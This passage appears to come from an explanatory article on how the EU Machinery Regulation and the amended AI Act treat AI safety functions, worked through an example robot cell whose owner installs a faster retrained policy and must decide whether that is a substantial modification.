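IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the expert group endorsed four chapters of the Commission's guide on 5 November 2026, including one on cybersecurity, but that the editors had not yet fully agreed on the text about AI safety functions. Even when finished, the Commission's guide will not be binding.

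Industry associations asked for more time in *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025) because companies and authorities might interpret the rules differently. ETUC, the European trade union confederation, opposed the request, which it said would delay outside assessment of AI systems until at least 24 months after the guide covered the topic. The associations are right that the wording is unclear, but a delay would have removed independent checks from the safety components whose reliability is hardest to demonstrate. The EU amended the Regulation in July 2026 without changing the January date or the list of learned safety components.

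### The AI Act after July 2026

That amendment was part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, which also changed the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The EU moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where most duties for high-risk systems no longer apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. They will cover matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, says manufacturers should not in principle need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

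Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, criticise the wait. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and never applies the emergency brake, and neither the driver nor a safety representative can find out why. They also object to manufacturers relying on AI Act standards in the meantime, because standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee.

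The gap is narrower than this suggests. From January 2027, a learned braking system that counts as self-evolving will need an outside assessment and must record its safety-related decisions. The Omnibus also sets August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI in the other products that the AI Act still covers directly, so machinery will fall behind only if the Commission misses its deadline. But Ståhl and Romani have a point about the records, which the Machinery Regulation requires only so that manufacturers can demonstrate conformity to authorities. It gives the driver no right to see them.

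The two laws also define a safety component differently. The AI Act's definition includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, even if protecting them is not its purpose. A task policy that could damage a machine inside the fence might fit that wording. But as adopted in 2024, the AI Act treated a product's safety component as high-risk only if the product also needed outside assessment. A cell that its manufacturer may assess alone would not meet that condition. The Commission could remove the remaining doubt when it writes the new machinery requirements.

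### A faster policy in the example cell

Suppose the designer of the example cell used a safety-rated limit to hold the arm to 1 m/s and put the door 480 mm from the restricted space, leaving out the small allowances. The owner then installs a retrained policy that works best when the arm can move at 2 m/s and reach 300 mm further towards the door.

If the owner leaves the safety-rated limits unchanged, the arm still cannot exceed them. The policy may often run into the limits and stop the robot, but the door is far enough away. If the owner raises the limits to suit the policy, the edge of the restricted space moves to 180 mm from the door and the required distance rises to 800 mm, so the door is 620 mm too close.

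| Assessment | Limits unchanged | Limits raised |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the stopping circuit | Stands, unless stops become much more frequent | Stands on the same condition, if the hardware is unchanged |
| Stopping time and door distance | Stands | Measure and calculate again |
| Position and height of the fence | Stands | Check against the larger space |
| Parts lost in mid-swing | Stands for the same parts and grips | Repeat at the higher speed |
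| Entries and restarts | Count again | Count again |
| Fire, breakage and faulty products | Test again | Test again |

A part released horizontally from 1.5 m, for instance, would land 1.1 m away instead of 0.55 m.

Whether the owner has also made a "substantial modification" is a separate legal question. Under the Machinery Regulation, a change counts only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve modifying the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. A digital change can qualify, but a new control policy does not qualify just because it is new.

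If the old limits stay in place, retraining the policy is normally not a substantial modification under this test, because the cell needs no new safeguards. If the limits are raised, the result depends on how the owner corrects the door distance. Moving the existing door and fence outwards by 620 mm adds no new kind of safeguard and needs no new safety logic, so on a literal reading it is probably not a substantial modification. An authority could still disagree, especially if the owner also adds fence panels and changes the safety controller.

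Fitting guard locking to the door is more likely to qualify, because it adds a protective device that the safety controller has to operate. Strengthening the robot's base to withstand the faster motion could also qualify. This gives the owner a slightly perverse incentive to choose a solution that doesn't qualify, even if a lock would protect workers better.

If the modification is substantial, the owner takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machinery, including a risk assessment, technical documentation, a declaration of conformity and the CE marking. The owner can do the assessment alone if the policy only picks parts, but a notified body must take part if the owner replaces the door with a self-evolving person detector that stops the robot.

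The integrator can avoid much of this uncertainty by planning for retraining from the start. It could assess the cell at 2 m/s and full reach, put the door where those limits require, and state in the documentation that any policy may run within them. A later policy would then be a change the manufacturer had foreseen. The cell would take up more floor space, but the owner could update the policy without moving the door.

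Even when a change is not a substantial modification, the EU law on work equipment, Directive 2009/104/EC, requires employers to arrange a special inspection if the change could make the equipment unsafe. US federal rules have no equivalent threshold at which the owner becomes the manufacturer. Employers must still guard the machine, and the lockout rule requires them to retrain workers when a change to a machine presents a new hazard.
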